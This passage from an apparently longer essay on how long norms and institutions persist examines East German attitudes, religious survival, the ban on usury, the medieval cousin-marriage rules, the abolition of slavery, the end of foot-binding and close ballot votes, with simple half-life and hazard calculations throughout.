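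It isn't clear what these findings imply for East Germans. Giuliano concludes that attitudes to redistribution adapt within one or two generations, which fits the 2007 forecast. But the immigrant study found that views on the role of government are among the slowest to change, and the surveys of East Germans cover both subjects. The comparison is also imperfect because immigrant families usually live among people with other views, whereas most East Germans stayed among other East Germans.

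### Halving for six hundred years

The Tatar families suggest a simple calculation. Suppose that children keep half of whatever distinguished their parents from everyone else, and that a generation lasts 30 years. The gap between two groups then halves every 30 years, leaving about 10 per cent of it after 100 years, about 0.1 per cent after 300 years, and about one part in a million after 600 years.

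The gap between the German towns can't have halved each generation. Voigtländer and Voth count 19 generations between 1350 and 1920, and halving a gap 19 times divides it by more than 500,000. For 0.29 standard deviations to remain, the towns would have had to start about 150,000 standard deviations apart. The largest possible difference between groups of 235 and 90 towns is about 2.2, which would require all the pogrom towns to be equally antisemitic and all the others equally tolerant. Even from that maximum, each generation must have kept about 90 per cent of the gap, so its half-life was at least 190 years.

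One explanation is that most people around a child in a small town agreed with the child's parents. In a Franconian town of two thousand people, the priest and the other children had learned the same stories as the parents, whereas an immigrant's daughter in Chicago hears different views at school than at home. Migration was also low. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that newcomers made up about 2 per cent of each generation before 1820 and perhaps 10 per cent afterwards, so more than half of the inhabitants in 1920 would have had ancestors in the same town in 1350. If newcomers arrived with average views and everyone else copied their elders perfectly, migration would have only halved the gap over that period.

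People copy attitudes imperfectly, but the towns also had sources of antisemitism that didn't depend on memory. Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968. Passion plays portrayed Jews as the killers of God. Anti-Jewish sculptures stayed on the church walls, so a child in 1800 could see the same one that a child had seen in 1400.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. Voigtländer and Voth measure the gap between towns in standard deviations, which means relative to the spread among towns at the time. If antisemitism had weakened everywhere in the same proportion, the absolute gap would have shrunk while the gap in standard deviations stayed the same. A town could therefore keep its rank for centuries even as antisemitism faded.

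Different parts of a gap may also fade at different rates. Suppose 80 per cent of a gap halves each generation, while the other 20 per cent, kept up by festivals or close-knit families, loses only 5 per cent. After one generation 59 per cent of the gap remains, which looks like rapid convergence. After twenty generations about 7 per cent remains, nearly all of it from the slow part. The slowing convergence between East and West Germans would fit a mixture of this kind, but 27 years is too short to distinguish it from steady halving. And if Conley and Kelly's doubts about the pogrom study are justified, there may be less persistence to explain.

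East Germany's government taught its values to each new generation through socialist lessons, youth organisations and a coming-of-age ceremony meant to compete with the churches' confirmation. The lessons and youth organisations ended with the state, and since then the survival of the regime's values has depended on parents, neighbours and memory. The ceremony, the *Jugendweihe*, is older than the regime and is still popular in the east, though it no longer includes an oath to socialism.

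## Religions that lasted and religions that did not

Unlike East Germany's youth organisations, churches, synagogues and monasteries have kept teaching their values as successive states fell. In *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, the blogger Cold Button Issues argues that most deliberate attempts to shape the distant future have failed, but concedes that religion is probably the best precedent for success. One reader replied that nobody has seriously tried to find a representative sample of such attempts. The religions most people can name are the ones that survived, so judging by them introduces survivorship bias.

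### Two faiths that ended

Akhenaten became pharaoh of Egypt around 1350 BC and raised the Aten, the disc of the sun, above every other god. He built a new capital for it at Amarna and sent workmen to chisel the name of Amun, until then the chief god, off monuments across the country. He reigned for about seventeen years. Within a few years of his death, the boy king Tutankhaten had changed his name to Tutankhamun, abandoned the new capital and restored the old cults. Later kings took the Aten's temples apart for building stone and left Akhenaten off their lists of rulers.

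The cult of the Aten depended heavily on Akhenaten. A hymn from Amarna describes the king as the only person who knows the god, which left little for anyone else to carry on after he died. Many of his subjects had probably never converted. Archaeologists have found figures of Bes and Taweret, household gods who protected mothers and children, in workers' homes even at Amarna, his capital.

The Cathars of southern France had much broader support. They believed that an evil power had made the material world. Historians disagree about how far they formed an organised church, since most of the evidence comes from their persecutors. A crusade against them began in 1209 and lasted twenty years. Inquisitors then questioned the population village by village, and in 1321 the authorities burned the last known Cathar holy man in the region. Only someone who had received the Cathars' main rite could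 give it to others, so each such execution removed one of the few people who could continue the faith.

But persecution doesn't always destroy a religion. The Waldensians, followers of a Lyon merchant who gave away his wealth in the 1170s, also faced crusaders and inquisitors, and they still exist. They had remote Alpine valleys to live in, and in 1532 they joined the Protestant Reformation, which had powerful allies. With less luck, they might have been destroyed too.

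### Counting communes

Nobody keeps a register of new religions. In 1996 the sociologist Rodney Stark made an informed guess that probably no more than one new religious movement in a thousand attracts over 100,000 followers and lasts a century. The nearest substitute for a register is the records of American communes, which include many that failed early and which researchers can use to compare religious communes with secular ones.

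The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared the lifespans of 200 nineteenth-century communes. According to *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (Sosis and Alcorta, 2003), he found that religious communes were about four times more likely than secular ones to survive in every year of their existence. This figure is a ratio of odds, which means that a religious commune's odds of ending in any given year were about a quarter of a secular commune's.

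An earlier count by Stephan and Stephan gives a better idea of yearly risk. Of 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900, 63 per cent of the religious ones and 17 per cent of the secular ones lasted ten years. If the yearly risk was constant within each group, about 4.5 per cent of surviving religious communes and 16 per cent of surviving secular ones ended each year, which gives half-lives of 15 and 4 years. The ratio between the risks is close to Sosis's, though the two lists probably overlap.

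By this estimate, religion helped communes last much longer, yet a typical religious commune lasted no longer than a typical national constitution. If 4.5 per cent of the surviving religious communes ended each year, only one in a hundred would reach its hundredth year.

Sosis's explanation is that communes have to stop people from enjoying the benefits without doing the work. Someone who doesn't believe in the group's purpose is unlikely to give up meat, sex or private property for it, so requiring such sacrifices keeps out the uncommitted and helps the remaining members trust one another. Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested this in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* by counting how many of 22 requirements, including celibacy, fasting, and bans on coffee and jewellery, each of 83 communes imposed. The 30 religious communes averaged seven and the 53 secular ones averaged three. Religious communes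 with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number made no detectable difference.

The theory alone doesn't explain that contrast, since giving up coffee is as hard for members of a secular commune as for members of a religious one. Sosis and Alcorta suggest that people will keep making a sacrifice for longer if they think it sacred, because experience can't disprove the reason for it. Secular communes promised a better life on earth, and members could see whether they had got one. The finding could also be partly an artefact of the records, because a commune that lasted eighty years had more time to make rules than one that lasted three, and historians have written more about it.

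An experiment on Israeli kibbutzim avoids this problem. Sosis and Bradley Ruffle paired anonymous members of the same kibbutz and gave each pair access to an envelope of 100 shekels. Each member decided how much to take, and whatever the pair left grew by half before they shared it. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and among religious men, those who attended synagogue more often took less. Regular prayer may have made these men more cooperative, or cooperative men may have been more willing to attend.

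The advantage of religion looks smaller among modern communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), traced 454 communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that 86 per cent of the religious ones survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other features. They conclude that religion has no direct effect on survival and that earlier researchers almost always got this wrong.

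That conclusion is too strong. Missing data reduced the regression to 233 communes, and religious communes still had about 1.5 times the odds of survival, compared with 1.8 times before the controls. The directories that Bader and colleagues used also leave out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Protestant group that has held its property in common for most of the period since the sixteenth century. Sosis's theory would predict the largest effect in these communities.

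In the same regression, each additional year of age raised a commune's odds of surviving by about 8 per cent. As with constitutions, either communes became more secure with age or the weaker ones had already failed. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, separates the age of a commune from the age of the design it copied. It found evidence that individual communes both mature and wear out, and that a commune is more likely to survive when its design is well established. A religion can benefit from this in a way a single commune can't, because its new congregations copy a model that others have tested.

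### What Christians kept and what they changed

Christianity began around AD 30 as a movement among Jews in Roman Palestine. In 367 Bishop Athanasius of Alexandria listed the 27 books of the New Testament, and nearly all churches still use the same 27. Most Christians still baptise new members and share bread and wine, as the first generation did. Congregations had bishops by the second century, and the Catholic and Orthodox churches have them today, although the church has split many times.

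The meaning of the texts has been less stable. In Luke's gospel, Jesus tells his followers to lend and expect nothing in return, and the Hebrew scriptures forbid Israelites to charge one another interest. Church authorities used these passages as the basis for a general ban on charging interest, then gradually stopped applying it.

| Year | Ruling on lending at interest |
|---|---|
| 325 | The Council of Nicaea forbids clergy to do it |
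| 1179 | The Third Lateran Council denies known usurers communion and Christian burial |
| 1311–12 | The Council of Vienne declares it heresy to insist that usury is not a sin |
| 1515 | The Fifth Lateran Council lets charitable pawnshops charge for their costs |
| 1745 | Pope Benedict XIV repeats the ban but allows lenders to claim for other reasons, such as a loss |
| 1830 | Rome tells confessors not to trouble people who lend at the legal rate |
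| 1917 | The Church's new legal code permits legal interest |

Catholic theologians never rejected the biblical texts against charging interest. They held that a lender could not charge for the loan itself but could ask for compensation if he had given up a profit elsewhere to make it. In medieval villages, where there was little to invest in, this exception rarely applied. By the nineteenth century almost anyone with money could have invested it, so the exception covered nearly every loan.

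About 650 years passed between the council that denied usurers burial and the ruling that confessors should leave them alone. Few deliberate rules have lasted as long as this ban on usury. But the text of Luke and the papacy both survived the end of the ban, so a historian who looked only at either one would miss the change.

The first Christians were not planning for anything on this scale. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, perhaps the oldest text in the New Testament, suggests that he expected Christ to return while some of his readers were still alive. He wrote his letters to settle disputes in particular congregations, and other people copied and collected them. He would probably recognise the later church's rites and its belief in the resurrection, but it is harder to guess what he would think of popes with armies or state-funded churches.

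Paul argued that non-Jewish converts did not need to be circumcised or follow all of Jewish law. This choice may have mattered enormously, because it made the movement much easier to spread. If nobody else would have won that argument, his decision was highly contingent, as well as having a very long effect. But other missionaries were already converting non-Jews, so the same change might have happened without him, and we can't test whether it would have.

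### The medieval ban on marrying cousins

The medieval Church's marriage rules may have changed how people think long after most people had forgotten the rules. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), argue that the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up Europe's clans by restricting marriage. From late antiquity it banned marriage between increasingly distant relatives, and by early in the second millennium the ban extended to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, adoption and arranged marriages, and encouraged couples to set up their own households. People who could no longer rely on a clan had to deal with strangers, and according to the theory they became more individualistic, less obedient and more willing to trust outsiders.

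Schulz and colleagues measured how many centuries each country had spent under the Western Church, allowing for migration since 1500, and used the spread of bishoprics to make a similar measure for 440 regions of Europe. They also measured the strength of kinship ties, partly through rates of cousin marriage. They compared these measures with 24 psychological outcomes, including surveys of trust, blood donations, and the number of parking tickets each country's United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York.

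Across countries, the correlation between time under the Western Church and an overall scale of individualism and fairness to strangers was 0.63. After controls for geography, an extra 500 years under the Church went with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in attachment to the existing social order, respect for tradition, the value people place on creativity, and trust in outsiders. A one-standard-deviation difference in kinship strength went with a difference of 0.23 to 0.61 standard deviations in the same outcomes. For comparison, the average in Sevilla's review of persistence studies was 0.28.

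The Eastern Church is a useful comparison because it taught much the same faith but never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage, and it enforced its rules less vigorously. With controls for geography, time under the Eastern Church had no clear association with the outcomes, though an effect would have been harder to detect because fewer countries belonged to it. The worldwide pattern also appeared between regions of the same European country, and among the adult children of immigrants in Europe, who live under the same laws as their neighbours but whose parents came from places with different histories.

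Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a natural experiment. Medieval Catholic Europe also developed universities, trading cities and new legal systems, any of which could have encouraged trust in strangers. Communities that were already becoming individualistic may have accepted the marriage rules more readily. Similarity between neighbours is also a problem. *Neighbours and relatives*, a review of published cross-cultural correlations, concludes that it can often explain associations that researchers had treated as causal. Schulz and colleagues adjusted their country-level estimates for proximity and shared ancestry, and most held up, but Conley and Kelly's results give reason to doubt that this adjustment is enough.

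*Why Europe*, a related study, tracks medieval cities over time and reports that exposure to the Church contributed to the growth of self-government. It found more self-governing cities where and when the marriage bans were stricter. This makes an early effect on institutions more plausible, but there is still a gap of several centuries between this evidence and the modern surveys.

If the theory is right, the effect outlasted the rule. In 1215 a Church council narrowed the ban on cousin marriage from sixth cousins to third cousins, and many Protestant countries later allowed first cousins to marry. The rule was deliberate, but the bishops meant it to prevent what they regarded as incest. They did not intend to make people centuries later more trusting of strangers or more willing to follow rules.

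### Losing believers from one generation to the next

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated in 2025 that the number of Christians grew to about 2.3 billion between 2010 and 2020, while their share of the world's population fell from 30.6 to 28.8 per cent. About three adults left Christianity for each one who joined. The Muslim share rose by 1.8 percentage points to 25.6 per cent, mainly because Muslims are younger and have more children. If the Christian share kept shrinking at the 2010–2020 rate, it would halve in about 115 years, but birth rates and conversion could easily change before then.

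In the United States, Pew found that 62 per cent of adults were Christian in 2023–24, down from 78 per cent in 2007, although the share had been fairly stable since about 2020. Only 46 per cent of the youngest adults called themselves Christian, compared with 80 per cent of the oldest, so the overall share is likely to fall further as older people die, unless the young become more religious.

Jörg Stolz and three colleagues proposed in 2025 that this decline usually follows a sequence. First a generation attends services less often than its parents did, then a later one says religion matters less, and eventually people stop identifying with a religion. They found this pattern by comparing age groups in over a hundred countries. Most African countries are at the beginning of the sequence and much of Europe is near the end. But this compares different countries at the same moment, so it is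 still a prediction that Africa will follow Europe.

In 2005, David Voas and Alasdair Crockett estimated how quickly religion fades within British families. Two religious parents had about an even chance of passing on their religion, and one religious parent had about half that chance, while parents without a religion nearly always raised children without one. They described this as a half-life of one generation. Christianity has lasted for more than sixty generations, so for most of its history parents must have passed it on far more reliably, or converts must have replaced the people who left.

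### Why some religions last

Raising children in the faith is one of the best-supported explanations for why some religions last. The evidence includes the British figures and a comparison of two strict American groups that shared their property. The Shakers required celibacy, so they depended on converts and adopted children. They reached several thousand members in the nineteenth century but have since dwindled to a handful. The Hutterites have large families, teach their children in their own colonies, and now number around 50,000. Two groups are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison agrees with the studies of how families and villages pass on values.

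Copying texts preserves their wording, but that may not be enough to preserve a religion. Mani, a prophet in third-century Persia, thought earlier religions had become corrupt because their founders had left others to write down their teachings, so he wrote his scriptures himself. His followers carried them as far as North Africa and China. The religion lasted more than a thousand years under repeated persecution, and then died out.

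Manichaeism also had many separate centres, which is another common explanation for why religions last. If a religion has ten centres, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of disappearing within a century, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. If one ruler can destroy them all together, the chance is still 50 per cent. Akhenaten's cult was close to this second case. Christianity's centres were more independent, and it survived when it almost vanished from North Africa and when its early communities in China disappeared. These cases support the explanation, but nobody has tested it on a list of religions that includes those that died out.

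Reinterpretation is the hardest explanation to test. When Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70, Jews could no longer perform the sacrifices their law required, and rabbis gradually put prayer and study in their place. It is hard to see how Judaism could have continued without some such change. But as with flexible constitutions, part of the apparent benefit depends on what counts as an ending. A religion that changes its rules and keeps its name counts as a survivor, while a group that breaks away over the same change may count as a new religion.

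## The abolition of slavery

Slavery was lawful in much of the world for thousands of years, and now no country's law permits it. Its abolition shows that a very old norm can end and that a deliberate moral change can spread worldwide. It is less clear whether abolition would have happened without the people who campaigned for it. Hardly any Christian would defend slavery today, but Christian theologians defended it for about 1,500 years, and churches were major slaveholders. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown cited this history on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a reason to doubt that Christianity was bound to end slavery eventually.

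### Abolition and its reversals

| Year | Place | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1794 | France | Abolishes slavery in its colonies |
| 1802 | France | Napoleon restores it |
| 1807 | Britain | Bans the slave trade but not slavery |
| 1833 | Britain | Passes an act to free the enslaved across most of the empire and pay their owners |
| 1848 | France | Abolishes slavery for good |
| 1865 | United States | Abolishes slavery by constitutional amendment, except as a punishment for crime |
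| 1888 | Brazil | Becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery |
| 1926 | League of Nations | Adopts the Slavery Convention, whose members promise to end slavery step by step |
| 1981 | Mauritania | Becomes the last country to abolish slavery |

The first French abolition lasted eight years. It followed a revolt that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, where enslaved people had largely freed themselves before the French government changed the law. When Napoleon restored slavery, his troops reimposed it in Guadeloupe, but in Saint-Domingue the former slaves defeated them and founded Haiti in 1804.

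Earlier attempts had also failed to last. Wang Mang, who took the Chinese throne in AD 9, banned the sale of slaves and withdrew the ban three years later. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes several later Chinese rulers who tried to limit or abolish slavery, but it returned under new dynasties. In England and France, slavery had died out by the end of the twelfth century, yet both countries later built colonies that depended on it. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) explains that Europeans of the time spoke of slavery as existing "beyond the line", meaning in a distant region where ordinary moral standards were looser.

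The abolitions of the nineteenth century generally lasted longer than earlier ones. William Walker, an American adventurer who had made himself president of Nicaragua, revoked the country's 1824 abolition in 1856, but he lost power the following year. One difference was that the world's strongest power now opposed slavery. After 1815 Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. This describes most of the world fairly well, but it is a little too strong, because Haiti abolished slavery while Britain was still trading slaves, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780.

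### Law, condemnation and practice

Legal abolition, public condemnation and the end of the practice came at different times. In Britain, condemnation came first. A national campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, but Parliament did not vote to free enslaved people until 1833. Brown points out that most Britons gave up nothing by signing, since the enslaved people and their owners were overseas. In Mauritania, the law changed first. The country abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make owning a person a crime until 2007.

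Slavery can also continue under another name. Because the Thirteenth Amendment allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, Mississippi could open a prison farm at Parchman in the 1900s where convicts picked cotton under threat of the whip. The worst abuses there ended only in the 1970s, after legal action.

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tested the norm against slavery much more severely. According to MacAskill, Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up a quarter of its workforce. Forced labour in the Soviet Union peaked in 1946 at six million people, or 8 per cent of the working population. Neither government made slavery legal again. They classified their captives as deported workers, prisoners of war or convicts, which suggests that open slavery was still hard to defend, though this gave the people in the camps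 little protection.

German forced labour ended because the Allies won the war. The Nuremberg tribunal then sentenced Fritz Sauckel, who had run the labour programme, to death. The Soviet Union, which was on the winning side, held huge numbers of people in camps until after Stalin's death in 1953. If Germany had won, its forced labour might have lasted for decades, so the norm's recovery there resulted more from Germany's defeat than from the strength of the norm.

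Public condemnation of slavery has been more durable, though not universal. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria, enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and children and published a religious defence of it. Many Muslim scholars condemned the group, and it lost its last territory there in 2019.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, produced the latest global estimate of modern slavery, for 2021, with the International Organization for Migration and the human rights group Walk Free. On any given day that year, 49.6 million people were living in modern slavery, according to Walk Free's *Global findings*. About 22 million of them were in forced marriages. The ILO counted the other 27.6 million as forced labourers, including nearly 4 million whose work was imposed by states. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery*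 (2022) reported that forced labour and forced marriage had both increased significantly in five years, although hidden victims are hard to count and better methods may find more of them.

The 27.6 million people in forced labour today are about seven times as many as were enslaved in the United States in 1860. But they are only about 0.35 per cent of the world's population, whereas about one American in eight was enslaved in 1860, and by one estimate a fifth of Ethiopia's population was enslaved in the 1930s. The categories differ, since most of today's victims are not legally anyone's property. Abolition seems to have greatly reduced slavery in places where it was a basic institution, without coming close to ending forced labour.

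### Whether slavery was already in decline

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and British manufacturers increasingly wanted free trade instead of a protected market for colonial sugar. If he was right, the campaigners hastened the end of an institution that was already failing, and abolition did not depend much on a choice that could have gone the other way.

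Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abandoned a thriving business. Later evidence mostly supports him on this point. More Africans crossed the Atlantic as slaves in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s, even though Britain had left the trade. After emancipation, the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half. The government paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40 per cent of its annual spending. MacAskill cites an estimate that suppressing the trade from 1807 to 1867 cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income each year. Britain would probably not have paid so much to end something that was about to end by itself.

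Wyman-McCarthy considers only the first half of Williams's thesis disproved. The second half, that free-market ideas helped turn Britain against slavery, has held up better. Brown also grants that slavery had weakened in some colonies, such as Barbados, and that by the 1820s more of the British elite thought free labour superior. He thinks historians still have work to do on how abolition was connected with the Industrial Revolution, which began in the same country at about the same time. Drescher's figures are consistent with such a connection, since a country growing rich from industry could better afford to buy out its slave owners.

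Even a fully mechanised economy would have had uses for slaves, because owners have also used them as servants, soldiers and clerks, and exploited them sexually. This counts against the broader economic argument that machines would eventually have made slaves useless. Mechanisation would probably have reduced the number of slaves, but that is different from making it illegal to own one. Brown also knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders as a group gave up slavery because it no longer paid, and machines did not become common in the cotton harvest of the American South until after the Second World War.

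### Revolts and wars

Some critics think this debate gives too much credit to British reformers. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill describes a moral change and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. MacAskill's book singles out Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who shamed slaveholders with theatrical protests, but does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, or Abraham Lincoln.

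MacAskill defends this choice by arguing that enslaved people resisted in every slave society, so resistance alone can't explain why a successful campaign arose in Britain and nowhere earlier. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but a cause that is always present can still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by fighting, and in the United States it took a civil war to overcome the slaveholding states. Persuasion explains abolition much better in Britain than in either of those countries.

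Schliesser's objection changes the list of causes, but it doesn't show that abolition was inevitable. For thousands of years before the Haitian Revolution, slave revolts had failed to end slavery, and the side that opposed slavery could have lost the American Civil War.

### How different history could have been

Brown's own explanation begins with the American Revolution, when American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade and the British blamed American planters. Many people had long thought slavery wrong without doing anything about it, but now they could use the issue to discredit an opponent. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade also became a way to show that the nation was still virtuous. Evangelicals also hoped it would make piety fashionable, and Quakers hoped it would strengthen their identity as a group.

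Brown thinks that if the American colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and London would hardly have dared to interfere with slavery there. He considers Thomas Clarkson especially important. Clarkson helped found the campaign in his twenties and worked on it until the British slave trade ended in 1807. But Brown says that if Clarkson had died in childhood, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

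Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises how much depended on the historical moment, while MacAskill emphasises how much depended on what activists chose to do. The difference affects which lessons can be drawn from the case. If the campaign needed a lost war to succeed, equally determined people in 1750 might have achieved very little, and the activists of 1787 relied on an event they had not brought about.

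Once the movement existed, its success became more likely because campaigners could take advantage of political changes they had not caused. The politicians who banned the slave trade in 1807 came to power for unrelated reasons and governed for only about a year. The electoral reform of 1832 had other aims, but it produced a Parliament willing to free the slaves. If a favourable Parliament had only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any year, a lobby that lasted fifty years would have had a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Even so, success could have taken much longer. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leader of the campaign in Parliament, reportedly would have been content to see slavery end within seventy years.

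The historian David Eltis argues that the spread of liberal ideas made abolition more likely. People who believed in equal rights had trouble defending slavery, so the contradiction would have put pressure on it even without this particular campaign. MacAskill answers that societies can tolerate such contradictions for a long time. The United States was founded as a republic on the principle of liberty, but it kept slaves for almost ninety years and conscripted soldiers until the 1970s. Opposition to slavery in France would support Eltis if it had arisen independently, but the founder of the main French abolitionist society was inspired by a visit to London.

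Brown has given different accounts of how likely abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, given what the world was like in the eighteenth. In *Asterisk* he said that abolition was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. In both interviews he suggested that slavery could otherwise have lasted into the twentieth century.

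That is a claim about delay, and it implies much less influence over the far future than a claim that slavery would never have ended without the campaign. Suppose that without the campaign, slavery in the British colonies would have ended in 1950 instead of 1833. The campaign then brought abolition forward by 117 years and spared several generations from slavery. If the ban lasts until the year 3000, its persistence will be 1,167 years, but its contingency will be only 117/1,167, or 0.10. MacAskill allows that the delay might have been centuries or even millennia. If so, the contingency would be far higher, but we can't determine from evidence about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries whether slavery would have survived until 2500.

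Abolitionists sometimes aimed to end slavery permanently. A reader of the Cold Button Issues post on longtermism quotes words attributed to Lincoln, that a constitutional ban would settle the matter "for all coming time", though the reader was unsure of the source. Most campaigners had more immediate goals. Brown says many of them expected slavery to decline gradually once the trade stopped, and began to press for emancipation only after that didn't happen.

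### How foot-binding ended in a generation

Slavery took more than a century to abolish worldwide, but footbinding in China, another very old custom, disappeared much faster. From about the eleventh century, Chinese families began to bind their daughters' feet, usually starting between the ages of six and eight, bending the toes under the sole to make the foot a few inches long. It was extremely painful and left women partly crippled. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the area. The Manchu rulers banned it in 1665 without success, and another ban failed in 1847.

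*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to successive groups of girls, since older women's bound feet could not return to normal. Families in the area abandoned a practice some nine centuries old within about twenty years.

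Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, argues that foot-binding lasted so long and ended so quickly because it was a convention, a practice that each person follows because others do. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they expected men's families to reject a girl with natural feet. A family could dislike the custom and still follow it, since giving it up alone would have ruined their daughter's marriage prospects. Mackie compares this with Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The right was safer because Sweden's neighbours drove on that side, but no Swede could have made the change alone.

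A numerical example shows how a change can start. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves, and binding a daughter's feet is worth 0 to a family when every family does it. The value of binding rises by 0.2 for each other family that stops, because a girl with bound feet then has an advantage over more rivals. Leaving her feet natural is worth −20 when every other family binds, because nobody will marry her, but this value rises by 0.8 for each other family that stops.

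When 25 other families have stopped, natural feet are worth 0, so the families that gave up binding are no worse off than under the old custom. When 34 have stopped, natural feet are worth 7.2 and binding is worth 6.8, so even a family thinking only of itself does better by stopping. Everyone else then has a reason to follow, and the custom ends. Once all 100 families have stopped, each is much better off than at the start.

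The reformers used pledges to reach those numbers. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave members' daughters someone to marry. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and explained the medical harm, which lowered the number of families that had to stop before others would follow. Opinion had changed by the time a ban came in 1912, and the ban succeeded in many places.

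Mackie's account explains why the earlier bans failed, since the threat of punishment did nothing to provide husbands for girls with natural feet. It doesn't prove that the pledges caused the change. He also discusses another explanation, that new jobs, schools and transport were drawing women away from the traditional family at the same time. In 1996 he predicted that pledges could also help end female genital cutting in Africa. Two years later he learned that villages in Senegal had already invented the same method without knowing of his article, and that it had worked in one called Malicounda. This is encouraging for the theory, but a few successful villages are weak evidence without a count of the villages where pledges failed.

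Slaveholders profited from slavery whatever other people did, so it did not collapse in this way. A pledge by half of Jamaica's planters to free their slaves would not have given the other half a reason to free theirs. Reformers had to outvote, pay or defeat the slaveholders. How long a practice has lasted is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can end, and it helps more to know who would still want it if everyone else stopped.

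### The next thousand years

Slavery has been illegal in every country only since 1981, or for 45 years, though Britain's ban has lasted 193 years, since the act of 1833. The norm has outlasted the British Empire, which did most to spread it. Britain lost its empire after the Second World War, and the former colonies kept the ban. Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolished slavery in 1962, when Britain could no longer dictate to much of the world.

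How much we can learn about the future from the survival of abolition depends on how many independent cases there are. Suppose that 100 countries had each gone 100 years without restoring slavery, and that each had decided independently. Together they would provide 10,000 country-years without a reversal. We could then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant risk of reversal above 0.03 per cent a year, so any one country would have at least a 74 per cent chance of keeping its ban for another thousand years.

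But the countries are not independent. Most of them abolished slavery in a single wave, under British pressure or following other countries, and they have since signed the same treaties. As with Conley and Kelly's neighbouring towns, a hundred similar cases may hold little more information than a few. If the whole world is counted as one case, it has gone 178 years since 1848 without a lasting reversal, which rules out only hazards above 1.7 per cent a year. At 1.7 per cent, half of such norms would end within 41 years and practically none would last a thousand years. At 0.05 per cent, which fits the same record, about 61 per cent would last a thousand years.

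These figures also assume that the hazard stays constant, and two centuries of history provide no evidence about conditions that have not yet arisen. Knowing why people keep a norm helps a little. A family that bound a daughter's feet in Beijing today would harm her chances of marriage, so families have a reason to avoid the practice even without a law. But an employer who could legally own workers might still profit from it, so the ban on slavery needs people willing to enforce it.

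## Laws passed by narrow votes, and money left in perpetual trusts

American states often put proposed laws to a public vote and have decided hundreds of them by tiny margins. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared proposals that narrowly won with proposals that narrowly lost. This is close to rerunning a vote with the opposite result, which nobody can do with the British vote of 1833 to see how much longer slavery would have lasted. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he calls this the first systematic evidence on whether such decisions still affect which policies are in place decades later.

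### Barely passed and barely failed

Suppose one state approves a measure with 50.4 per cent of the vote and another rejects a similar one with 49.6 per cent. The measures were almost equally popular, and rain in one county could have reversed either result. A large group of measures that narrowly passed should therefore resemble a large group that narrowly failed in everything except the result, so the failed measures show what would have happened if the others had failed too. Dell's study of the mita used the same design, but it relied on a single boundary, where one unusual valley could distort the results. Freitas-Groff had hundreds of separate votes, so a local peculiarity matters much less.

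Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies put to voters since 1900 whose vote share fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. *How long do policy changes matter*, his summary for people who plan charitable spending, reports that just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force after 100 years, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

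Immediately after the vote, all the winning proposals were law and none of the losing ones were, a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap shrank by about 60 points over the century, just over 20 because winners were repealed and nearly 40 because losers were later adopted. Counting only repeals would miss most of this erosion, which is why Tarsney asks whether the alternative would have lasted too.

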